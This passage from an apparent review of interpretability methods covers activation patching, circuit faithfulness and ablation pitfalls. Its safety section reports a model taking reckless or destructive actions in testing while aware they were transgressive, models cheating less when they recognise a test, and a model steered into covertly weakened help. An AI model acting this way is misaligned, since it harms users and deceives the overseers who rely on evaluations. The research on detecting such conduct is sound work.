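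They proved that, under five assumptions, a suitable map exists for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. The two most important assumptions are that every input produces a different activation at each layer, and that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer. The first lets the map identify the input from the activation, and the second lets it select an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map can in effect be a lookup table. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that the network solves the task.

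Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that can't do the task. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences about two people, and built the maps from reversible neural networks. The hypothesised variable was whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With an eight-layer map, interchange accuracy was close to 100% throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, including before the first training step, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Flexible maps could also align the algorithm with two smaller models that never learned the task.

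In a simpler task, a three-layer network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal within both pairs or unequal within both. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, so the intermediate results seemed easier to find in the earlier layers. That difference disappeared with non-linear maps, which were near-perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

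These results show that high interchange accuracy does not prove that the network implements the algorithm when the map is unrestricted. A sufficiently flexible map can do the computation itself and use the network only to output the answer.

These results are much less damaging to DAS with linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress and came close to 100% only after full training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may contribute something that the network doesn't compute. Linear maps can also miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

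The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the map or that the map will work on new inputs. Even the non-linear maps stayed near 50% for one hypothesis, that the three-layer network copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step. When the training and test sentences for the language models used different names, accuracy on the test sentences was low, so the near-perfect scores depended on names used in training. A test with new names would have revealed the problem with these maps, although it did not reveal the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 small.

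### Controls for a learned direction

The easiest control is to patch the whole component. If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole component, the researcher should suspect a dormant pathway or a cancellation and find out which connected part is responsible.

To test a direction in an MLP, the experimenter splits it with the matrix $W$ and patches the connected part, rescaled to length 1. For a larger subspace, the experimenter can patch the connected and disconnected parts as separate directions, so that a difference in one can't change the other. Makelov and colleagues did this with a 100-dimensional subspace of the layer-8 MLP. Splitting the patch lowered the reduction in the logit difference from 62% to 17%, even though the split patch replaced twice as many dimensions. For a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, the reduction was 190% before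 the split and 200% after. The split is harder to define in the residual stream because the later heads together read all of it, so the researchers had to rely on earlier work to decide which heads mattered.

The experimenter also needs to measure the normal pathway without a patch. If an MLP passes on the order of the names, its output along the direction that later heads read should differ between the two orders, with the same sign as the patch's effect and a comparable size. The experimenter can compute this difference from activations saved for the patching experiment. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a correlation can't establish a causal role. Its absence can still count against one, because a component can't pass on a difference that its output doesn't contain.

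An experimenter can randomise the weights of only the component under test or of the whole network. If the search still succeeds when only the component is random, the trained parts around it are enough to produce the effect. If the search still succeeds when the whole network is random, the computation comes from the search itself. The whole-network control probably wouldn't have revealed the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 small, because that direction depended on trained heads before and after the MLP. A study that makes a claim about one component should therefore run both controls, with the same training data and number of adjustable parameters as the main experiment.

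A control with shuffled labels measures how much the search can memorise. For the name task, the experimenter could assign "first" or "second" at random to each pair of names, derive the answers that patches should produce from these labels, and run the search again. Each pair must keep its label, and the test sentences must reuse the same pairs in new contexts. Otherwise even a search that had memorised every label would score at chance, and the control would wrongly suggest that the search cannot memorise. Only accuracy above that of the shuffled version counts in favour of the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues trace this control to work on probes and note that researchers had applied it to interventions by 2024.

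Limiting the search's capacity makes all of these comparisons easier to interpret. The experimenter can start with one direction, then allow more dimensions, then a small non-linear map, and report the accuracy at each step for both the trained and the random network. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps distinguished the trained network from the random one, while the eight-layer map scored close to 100% on both. It is reasonable to stop before the random network starts to succeed. If the trained network succeeds only beyond that point, the experimenter can't tell whether the success comes from the network or the map.

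More varied training data also make the search less likely to find a direction that works only on the training examples. When Makelov and colleagues trained directions on sentences with only two names, the effect was much larger on the training sentences than on a test set with all the names. The search also found small effects in some layers where it had found none with the full dataset. If the experimenter runs the search at many layers and reports the best layer, each shuffled or random control should repeat the search at every layer.

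## Testing whether a localized circuit holds beyond the experiment that found it

A circuit is a larger claim than a direction. It names a set of components, and often the connections between them, and says that these carry out a task while the rest of the network contributes little. The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. With the logit difference as the measure, the circuit's faithfulness is

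$$100\times\frac{\text{logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated}}{\text{logit difference of the full network}}.$$

A score of 100% means the circuit favors the correct answer as strongly as the full network does. A higher score means the circuit favors it more strongly, and a negative score means the circuit favors the wrong answer.

Researchers find a circuit by running interventions with a particular set of prompts, ablation method and metric. An overfit circuit scores well under those conditions but fails when one of them changes. Testing on new prompts of the same kind catches only some of these failures, because the search can overfit to the ablation method as much as to the prompts.

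The best-studied example is GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, which completes the sentence about John and Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced it by hand and reported a faithfulness of 87%.

### Where the 87% comes from

Wang's team replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences that name three different people, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences keep the template but have no repeated name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, evaluated the same circuit with other choices:

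| Change to the evaluation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole head outputs | much higher |
| Use values from one three-name sentence instead of an average | lower (not statistically clear for connections) |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | higher |
| Test sentences where the repeated name comes first, not second | higher |
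| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%.

The last row follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 2 and the network's is 2.25, a ratio of 89%. The ratios for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

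Some of these choices have a right answer. Wang's team described the circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the test should ablate connections and treat token positions separately. That version gave a median score well over 100%, compared with the original 87%. The circuit as described therefore produces a stronger preference for the correct name than GPT-2 does, and the connections it leaves out must, on balance, weaken that preference.

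### When a new ablation asks a new question

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers that a compiler had built from programs, so they knew what each connection did. One of these models reports what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the characters' positions. Replacing that connection's value with its value on another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so by this test the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Setting the value to zero destroys the positions and breaks the model, so by that test it does.

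An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods overlooked a mismatch in ablations. The methods substituted values from other inputs, or approximated that substitution, but the reference circuit came from zero ablation, so all three seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues scored them against a circuit defined by the matching ablation, all three could recover it perfectly.

A lower score under a new ablation therefore does not always mean the circuit has failed. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation would remove that information, and the circuit would have to supply it too. Researchers have to decide in advance which task the circuit is supposed to explain.

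A circuit whose results differ between two ablations is harder to excuse when both remove roughly the same information, as an average over three-name sentences and a value from one such sentence do. The difference can still be innocent, because a single value also inserts information. Miller and colleagues show this with a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything with averages, accuracy stayed near one third, the rate for guessing. It fell to zero when they instead used values from an athlete in a different sport, because those values gave the model evidence for a wrong answer.

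*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops in a study of copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. A search algorithm called ACDC finds a circuit by testing connections one at a time and removing each one if replacing its values with values from an altered prompt barely changes the output.

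The four larger models were each more than 90% accurate, and under that ablation every one of their circuits kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy. When the researchers used average values instead, the circuits' mean accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the five models, even on the kind of prompt used to find them. When they used zeros, circuits from the larger models fell to near chance. These circuits work on new prompts, but their high scores depend on the ablation used to find them.

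### Several circuits for one behaviour

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran the search on three independent sets of prompts for each. This gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38.5% of all the connections that appeared in either, and two circuits from different bands shared 37%. Almost all of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore came from rerunning the search on new prompts of the same kind. Someone who had run only one search per band might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

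The circuits with different structures performed almost equally well. Testing a circuit on the prompts from another run in the same band changed its accuracy by less than 2% on average in every model. Circuits tested on other bands lost 2 to 3 percentage points. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models.

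The claim that no specialisation exists is less well supported than these results. To test it, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those they call specific to one band, and measured the gain on every band. In every model, the reported gains equal the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit, so the added set seems to have included every connection outside the core, many of which other bands share.

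They also attribute the small remaining advantage on a circuit's own band to the ablation method, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. But under zero ablation, accuracy in the larger models was too close to the minimum for any advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was 5 to 7 points, compared with 2 to 3 points under the original ablation, so weak specialisation remains possible. The method can detect strong specialisation, because it found circuits that differed in both structure and function in six small transformers trained to follow either of two rules.

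The study also shows that a lenient test can hide these differences. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In the largest model, the common core was about 12% accurate when the researchers kept only its own connections, and about 97% accurate when they kept all outgoing connections of its components. The higher accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the search found the right connections.

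Work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, which Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise, suggests that this problem is general. Méloux's team listed every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical functions. They found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted a single network. The number of valid explanations grew with network size. In other work, the team found that the gradient-based scores used by faster search methods vary widely between inputs.

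A circuit from one search can support the claim that its connections are enough for the task under the ablation used, but not that the model uses only those connections. Repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select give a better estimate of the circuit's stable part. In the copying study, this also raised accuracy by about five points.

### How compensation hides a cause

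One reason for the variety is self-repair, the compensation by later components described above. Tom McGrath and colleagues called it the Hydra effect.

In the earlier example, a head contributes 2 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.6. Suppose the logit difference is normally 3, with 2 from this head, 1 from everything else, and nothing from a backup head. If the main head's signal disappears, the backup head contributes 1.4, so the logit difference falls only to 2.4.

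| Intervention | Logit difference | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| Ablate the main head | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Ablate the backup head | 3.0 | 0 |
| Ablate both | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ablate the main head, hold the backup at its normal output | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A search that ablates one head at a time and keeps those with an effect of at least 0.7 would keep neither head, even though the main head accounts for two thirds of the logit difference.

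A search that removes components one at a time can keep the wrong head. If it tests the main head first, it measures a fall of only 0.6 and removes that head. The backup head then becomes important, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit has a faithfulness of 80% but contains the backup instead of the head that normally performs the function. ACDC avoids this error by working backwards from the output. It would test and remove the backup first, and removing the main head would then cause the full fall of 2.0.

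The last row isolates the main head's own contribution, while the ordinary ablation better predicts what would happen if a developer deleted that head. A study should state which of the two it reports.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An ablation that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the component doesn't matter. Similarly, a circuit with 150% faithfulness on half the prompts and 50% on the rest has a mean faithfulness of 100%.

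The circuit for John and Mary has this problem to some extent. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of its scores on individual prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The most extreme values probably come from near-zero denominators, on prompts where the full network hardly prefers either name. That doesn't explain the broad spread in the middle half, but two later studies that Bayat Makou and colleagues cite may help. One found that the circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. The other found that circuits traced for single prompts fall into families that depend on the sentence template. A circuit averaged over many prompts may therefore combine several mechanisms that the model uses on different sentences.

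In the copying study's largest model, circuits averaged 86% accuracy on bands other than their own, but accuracy depended on which band the circuit came from. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words have more connections. Someone who used a common-word circuit to predict the model's behaviour on rare words would be wrong much more often than they would expect from the average.

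Steering vectors can have the same problem. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) cites a study by Daniel Tan and colleagues in which the vectors' effects varied widely between inputs, partly depending on which position or token held the answer.

### Attention heads blamed for social bias

Alam's own study tests a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias. Alam prompts a model to choose between two social groups, for example which is more trustworthy, and labels a reply unfair if it picks one and fair if it declines. Alam then scores each head separately on the fair and unfair replies and ablates the heads that score highly only on the unfair ones.

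The score depends on how strongly a head writes along a reference direction, but the original description doesn't specify whether that direction should come from the head's own layer or the last layer. Alam tried both on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the two sets of ten heads had only two in common.

This ambiguity also affected the audit. Alam reconstructed the selection of the stored Qwen heads from the written procedure and recovered 3 of 10. Changing only the reference to the last-layer one used for the stored set recovered 7, and starting from the saved average scores recovered all 10. These results show that a written description can leave out choices that determine most of the result. They don't show that the original method's heads are irreproducible, because the stored heads came from Alam's reimplementation.

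Ablating the selected heads did not make either Qwen or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fairer. On 80 new questions, Qwen's share of unfair replies rose by 1.3 or 11.1 percentage points, depending on the reference. Llama's share rose by 8.6 points with the reference from each head's own layer. With the other reference, it fell by 12.7 points, but 25 of the 80 replies no longer fitted either label. Alam excluded this result because the ablation had damaged the model's answers.

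Random heads were a poor baseline because the effect of ablating them varied widely. Alam drew ten random sets per model from the same layers as the selected heads and discarded those that made too many replies unclassifiable. In Qwen, 76% of replies were unfair without ablation, and ablating the remaining random sets gave between 64% and 100%. Comparing the selected heads with only one random set could have made them look helpful, harmful or irrelevant, depending on the set.

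As a positive control, Alam ablated the heads that scored highly only on fair replies. This turned 8 refusals into unfair answers in Qwen and 13 in Llama, with no changes in the other direction. Alam takes this as evidence that the experiment could detect a real effect. The Llama result supports that, since it fell outside the range for random sets. In Qwen, ablating three of the nine usable random sets removed more refusals than the control did, so the control provides little evidence about those particular heads.

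Alam also found that pooling four styles of prompt gave a misleading correlation between the heads' score and the length of the reply. The pooled correlation was −0.758, which suggested that the method had found heads that respond to length. Within the separate styles, the correlations were −0.68, +0.22, −0.28 and −0.03. Most of the overall relationship came from differences between the styles. This didn't support the bias interpretation either, because in the style with the shortest replies the unfair label was almost the same thing as mentioning a social group.

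The audit used far fewer questions than the original study (60 instead of 2,516 to select heads) and ran compressed versions of the models, so it can't rule out that the original method works at full scale.

### Changing two components together

Circuit explanations often combine effects that researchers measured one component at a time. As shown earlier, single-site patching can leave the interaction between two sites undetermined. More is left undetermined as the number of sites grows. If the connections are linear and the effect on the output is a polynomial of degree three or less, describing that effect takes 10 coefficients for two sites, and single-site patching can determine 7 of them. For five sites, it can determine 16 of 56.

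Kadu and colleagues propose measuring the interaction directly. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when the upstream head's output is $u$ and the downstream head's output is $v$, and let 0 stand for a head's normal output. Their four-point contrast is

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

Here is an invented case:

| | Downstream output normal | Downstream output replaced | Effect of the replacement |
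|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream output normal | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Upstream output replaced | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The contrast is $0.9 - 1.0 - 1.5 + 2.0 = 0.4$, which is how much the downstream effect changes. A researcher who measured an effect of −0.5 in the ordinary network and assumed it still applied after the upstream change would predict 0.5 for the last run, but the observed value is 0.9.

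Single-site patching gives the two values in the top row. It generally gives neither value in the bottom row, because the downstream head recomputes its output when only the upstream head is patched. To fill the bottom row, the experimenter needs two more runs, one that holds the downstream output at its normal value and one that replaces it.

Kadu and colleagues ran these on the circuit for John and Mary, pairing upstream heads that signal which name to avoid with downstream heads that copy a name. They tested 256 joint replacements in each of 31 usable combinations of head pair and prompt. The typical contrast was 0.007 logits in the median combination, and its median ratio to the downstream head's typical effect was the 2.62% already mentioned. Individual replacements could deviate more, with the largest contrast in each combination reaching a median of 17.4% of the downstream head's typical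 effect.

The replication on 24 new prompts met both of its size criteria in all eight sentence templates, but the criteria were fairly loose. One allowed a typical contrast of up to 0.10 logits, about 14 times the first result. The other allowed up to 1% of the full range of the downstream head's effect, including exaggerated replacements. In the first experiment, that range was 6.5 times the typical effect, so 1% of it is about 6.5% of the typical effect. The template medians ran from 0.52% to 0.88% of the range, all above the first experiment's 0.43%. The interaction is still small, but the estimate of 2.62% may be optimistic.

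Kadu and colleagues repeated the test with control heads, which were upstream heads from layers 0 to 3 with no known role in the task, but the comparison remains unresolved. Most of the contrasts for the control heads were too close to numerical rounding error to measure reliably. Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, because the control heads also lie much earlier in the network than the heads they were compared with.

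The downstream heads' position, in layers 9 and 10 of a 12-layer network (counting from 0), may also explain much of the reassuring result. Once the experimenter fixes these heads' outputs, the outputs add to the residual stream, and only the last few components and the final normalisation can make them interact with the upstream change. The test also excludes the most important interaction in the published circuit, in which the upstream heads change what the downstream heads copy. A small contrast therefore supports adding the two heads' effects when both outputs are fixed, but not adding the results of two ordinary patches.

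Fitting a more flexible model to the single-site data did not replace the missing runs. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial whose typical error in predicting the contrasts was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero.

Changing the intervention doesn't always expose a problem, though. Kadu and colleagues also predicted that a circuit found with one family of interventions would lose much of its faithfulness when tested with another, whichever family was used to find it. The results didn't meet the criteria they had set for this prediction, and the circuits from the two families largely overlapped.

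### Held-out data and other models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) makes some of these checks routine. It provides separate data for finding a circuit, adjusting the method and testing it, and includes a private test set. For the task with John and Mary, the private set contains names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test set. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

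*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that used the benchmark to compare new search methods. One of the competition's measures is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and the full network's, taken over nine circuit sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the network. A perfect score is zero. The table shows part of the results for the name task and for simple multiple-choice questions about colours.

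| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Choices, Gemma-2 | Choices, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gradient estimate, values from an altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Selection of connections with consistent effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Scoring of whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

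On the same task, the method that scores whole paths from input to output was among the best on GPT-2 but not much better than random selection on Qwen. The method that keeps connections with consistent effects did very well in three columns and poorly in the fourth, where a simpler method did well. A team that developed either method only on GPT-2 would not have seen these weak results.

The methods in the two gradient rows use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and their scores again depend on the ablation used in the search. Every evaluation replaced activations with values from an altered prompt, and the search that used the same kind of value did better in all four columns. On GPT-2, its score was about ten times closer to perfect than the other search's. The private test set uses held-out prompts but the same ablation, so a good score doesn't rule out a circuit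 that fits only that ablation.

The choice of measure also affected the ranking. A second measure is the average faithfulness over circuit sizes, with higher being better, so circuits that favor the correct answer more strongly than the full network does get higher scores. On GPT-2's name task, a method that combines the scores of four others ranked highest by this measure, with 2.43, and scored 0.03 on the first measure. The method must have produced a different set of circuits for each score, one that closely matches the network and one that outperforms it, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 means an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one seems to depend on the measure.

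A separate track tested whether methods could find a particular variable inside an activation, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question or the answer token itself. For the answer token, copying the whole activation vector at the best layer gave the expected output in 100% of cases in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. A patch near the output can achieve this, so a perfect score at the best layer is not evidence that a method has isolated a variable. The position of the correct option was a harder test. In Llama, copying the whole vector succeeded in at most 68% of cases, compared with 91% for distributed alignment search and 94% for a version with a non-linear map. Arad and colleagues call for further controls on the non-linear version, citing work by Sutter and colleagues on flexible maps.

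## Deciding whether a safety claim can rest on an intervention

AI developers already cite evidence from inside their models when they assess safety. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with a safety document, the *System Card* (2026). It reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in testing to reach a user's goal. It also reports that, according to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them.

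That finding could inform several decisions, which need different evidence. A readable signal may be enough for an alarm. A developer who hopes to prevent the actions by strengthening the signal needs to know that the signal influences them, and can only learn this by changing it.

Steering has also served as a safeguard. At its release, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help with requests about building highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch, the methods in the system card included steering vectors, and the model's answers didn't mention the restriction to users. Anthropic has since modified the restriction. A vector used this way has to make the targeted answers worse without changing others, which doesn't require a theory of how the model designs a training pipeline.

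### Awareness of being tested

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly on the evidence of the company's alignment assessment, that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

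For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used the model's internals to estimate how often awareness of a test affected its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

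The definition is causal because it concerns awareness that shapes a choice, but readouts are not interventions. Suppose the model declines a tempting shortcut in two transcripts and the readouts show awareness of a test in both, but in one the model would have declined anyway. The readouts could look the same, so the true share of affected choices might be well above or below 43%. cheema makes the related criticism that the system card gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

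In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts a model to cheat and told the model in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. If this holds more widely, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises as tests will understate how often it cheats elsewhere. But the result comes from one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added sentence may also work as a warning to behave, which would reduce cheating even in a model that had already guessed it was being tested.

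Steering could test whether the model's own suspicion that it is being tested has the same effect. A developer could compute a steering vector from the difference between prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtract it from the model's activations during a safety evaluation. More misbehaviour would be worrying, but it wouldn't be enough to show that reduced suspicion was the cause. The test-like prompts might also be more harmful or more artificial, so the vector could capture those differences instead, or subtracting it might damage the model. To check for these explanations, the developer would need prompts matched for subject and harm, and comparisons with random vectors of the same size and vectors for unrelated concepts.

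### Proposed standards

Three groups of researchers have proposed rules for how papers should support claims like these. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu borrow a norm from econometrics. An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold before the data support the causal conclusion. For activation patching, they list three:

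- The patched components account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch doesn't activate dormant parallel pathways.
- The measure reflects the property of interest.

They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, and number the assumptions in a separate section. Authors should test each core assumption, show how the result changes without it, or state what finding would count against it. They should also explain what happens to the conclusion if the assumption fails.

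Lin and Liu examined ten prominent papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. In a larger audit, two coders found no such section in any of 30 papers. This second result adds almost no evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, not the main text where such a section would appear.

The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, since clear statements would be easy to code. But coding from abstracts could produce the same disagreement. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and don't offer the counts as estimates for the field. The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts.

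Joshi and colleagues want authors to match their wording to the rung of the causal ladder that their evidence reaches. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, authors can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes refusal, they can report that effect for the conditions tested, but they can't say that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold under new jailbreaks. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence, though this depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute the gap to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

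They place claims of necessity on the top rung, because such a claim concerns what the model would have done on the same prompt without the component. An experimenter can observe this counterfactual for a particular activation by rerunning the network on the same prompt with only that activation changed, keeping any random numbers used to sample the text the same. They consider most claims of this kind hard to verify, which is true in medicine, where nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the drug. It is also true of claims about a concept such as honesty, because someone first has to establish which activations represent it.

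Kadu and colleagues offer a more technical checklist for patching studies. Researchers should record whether they fixed their hypotheses, directions and criteria before or after seeing the data. They should save the activations and outputs that each intervention produces, and test any fitted account on new double interventions. In their statistics, they should treat heads, prompts or templates as the units where the design calls for it.

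The checklist also includes using equal intervention ranges when comparing two designs, because unequal ranges can distort the result. The researchers compared patching one site at a time with patching two together, to see which better separates rival accounts of a model. In 105 of 185 runs, patching two sites seemed worse at separating some pair of accounts. However, the single patches had gone up to 1.5 times the distance to the donor's value, while the joint patches had stopped at that value. When the researchers gave both designs the same range, the number of such runs fell to nine.

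Suppose a study patches a model's activations after the last layer and presents the result as evidence of where the model computes its answer. The patch is bound to succeed, yet it meets all of Lin and Liu's assumptions, since no other pathway leads to the next-token logits and the logit difference can be the right measure. Joshi and colleagues would object to the word "computes", but they would object equally to a single patch in a middle layer, which can be much more informative. The study could also follow every item on Kadu and colleagues' checklist. A reviewer who uses any of these standards still has to ask whether the experiment could have failed.

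The proposals handle other errors better. Kadu and colleagues' first item would reveal whether a direction or criterion was chosen after the results. Lin and Liu's assumption about dormant pathways is the one that failed for the MLP direction in GPT-2 small. Authors could still comply by describing a finding that would refute the assumption, without checking for that finding.

### Whether a safeguard needs an explanation

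Other researchers doubt that a safety tool has to rest on a causal explanation. Neel Nanda and colleagues took this pragmatic view in 2025, according to Joshi and colleagues. They argued that researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal. Researchers should then judge methods by the model's behaviour on those tasks, not by internal measures such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. A steering vector that reliably prevents harm would pass this test even if nobody knew why it worked. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism.

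Behaviour influences risk ratings in practice. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low in 2026, citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is evidence about other situations only if the method has found structure that matters there too. They point to model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question, steering vectors that become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that fail when the data change. In their view, a developer with a causal account would know which assumption to check and what failure to expect.

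These examples don't count strongly against the pragmatic view, because researchers found the failures by testing behaviour, as a pragmatist would. A causal account needs such tests too, since deployment can break its assumptions. The two views differ most on untested inputs. A tool's success rate on a held-out test set may be enough to justify using it if its users will send similar requests. But if some users will look for ways around it, a good average on ordinary requests does little to predict what they will find.

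Knowing the mechanism helps with that second situation. Suppose a vector after the last layer stops harmful answers by making "Sure" a less likely first word. A user could ask for a reply that begins with another word. A tester who knew how the vector worked would try this first, while someone who knew only its success rate might never think of it.

Lin and Liu's protocol is compatible with the pragmatic approach. It applies only to papers that make causal claims, so an engineering paper can describe what a tool does without explaining how it works.

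### Tests for each kind of claim

The table below combines the proposals with the controls described in earlier sections. It was made for this reference and is not a published standard. The compute estimates assume 200 pairs of prompts and a 32-layer model, so patching one position at every layer takes 6,400 runs.

| Claim | Tests required | Result that would defeat it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing this site can change the output | Patches on varied prompts; random vectors of equal size; separate scores for both answers | Random vectors do as well | 200 runs per site for each condition |
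| The network uses the site's information when it runs normally | Patches in both directions; a neutral ablation with a size-matched control; the site's natural difference between inputs; a patch of the whole component | The site doesn't differ between the inputs, or a dormant pathway produces the effect | About 1,000 runs per site |
| The computation happens here | An equal push along the output direction; renamed or recombined answers; patches of single components; a layer chosen on other data; an untrained copy | The output direction does as well, or the site's input already contains the result | Several full sweeps, or tens of thousands of runs, plus specially designed prompts |
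| The account predicts new inputs and interventions | Predictions written in advance for new templates, another ablation method and double interventions; repeated searches | Errors exceed a margin set in advance | Several times the original search; possible pairs of sites grow with the square of their number |
| A safety decision can rest on it | The complete safeguard on realistic inputs, at realistic base rates and against people trying to defeat it; tests for side effects | Misses, false alarms or side effects exceed a tolerance set in advance | Expert labels and adversarial testing, repeated when the model or its use changes |

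A safeguard doesn't have to pass every row. A steering tool needs only the first and last, as the pragmatic view suggests, and an alarm may need no intervention. The middle rows matter when the decision depends on cases that nobody can test directly. For example, a developer who claims that deleting a component removed a dangerous ability, and not just one way of using it, needs evidence about where that ability is located.

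The informative test that takes the least work should usually come first. Pushing along the output direction takes no more work than the original sweep, and it can show that a more laborious search for a mechanism isn't worthwhile. If researchers check the results as they arrive, their intervals should account for the repeated checks, as Asiaee's do.

### A patch that recovers 78% of a training gain

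*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes an alignment claim that can be checked against the table. Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt the same way with or without misleading additions. In one experiment, the additions suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Three of the training methods each kept one internal quantity the same as it was without the suggestion: the residual stream, the MLP activations or the attention patterns. A fourth trained the model to produce the same output.

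The researchers then examined what training had changed in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. They selected questions on which the original model followed the wrong suggestion and the trained model answered correctly. They ran the original model on each question, replacing one activation with the trained model's activation on the same prompt. For the model trained on its residual stream, replacing the residual-stream vector at the last prompt token after layer 26 corrected the answer in 78% of cases. The researchers call this a single mid-layer patch and take it as evidence that the three internal methods share a concentrated pathway.

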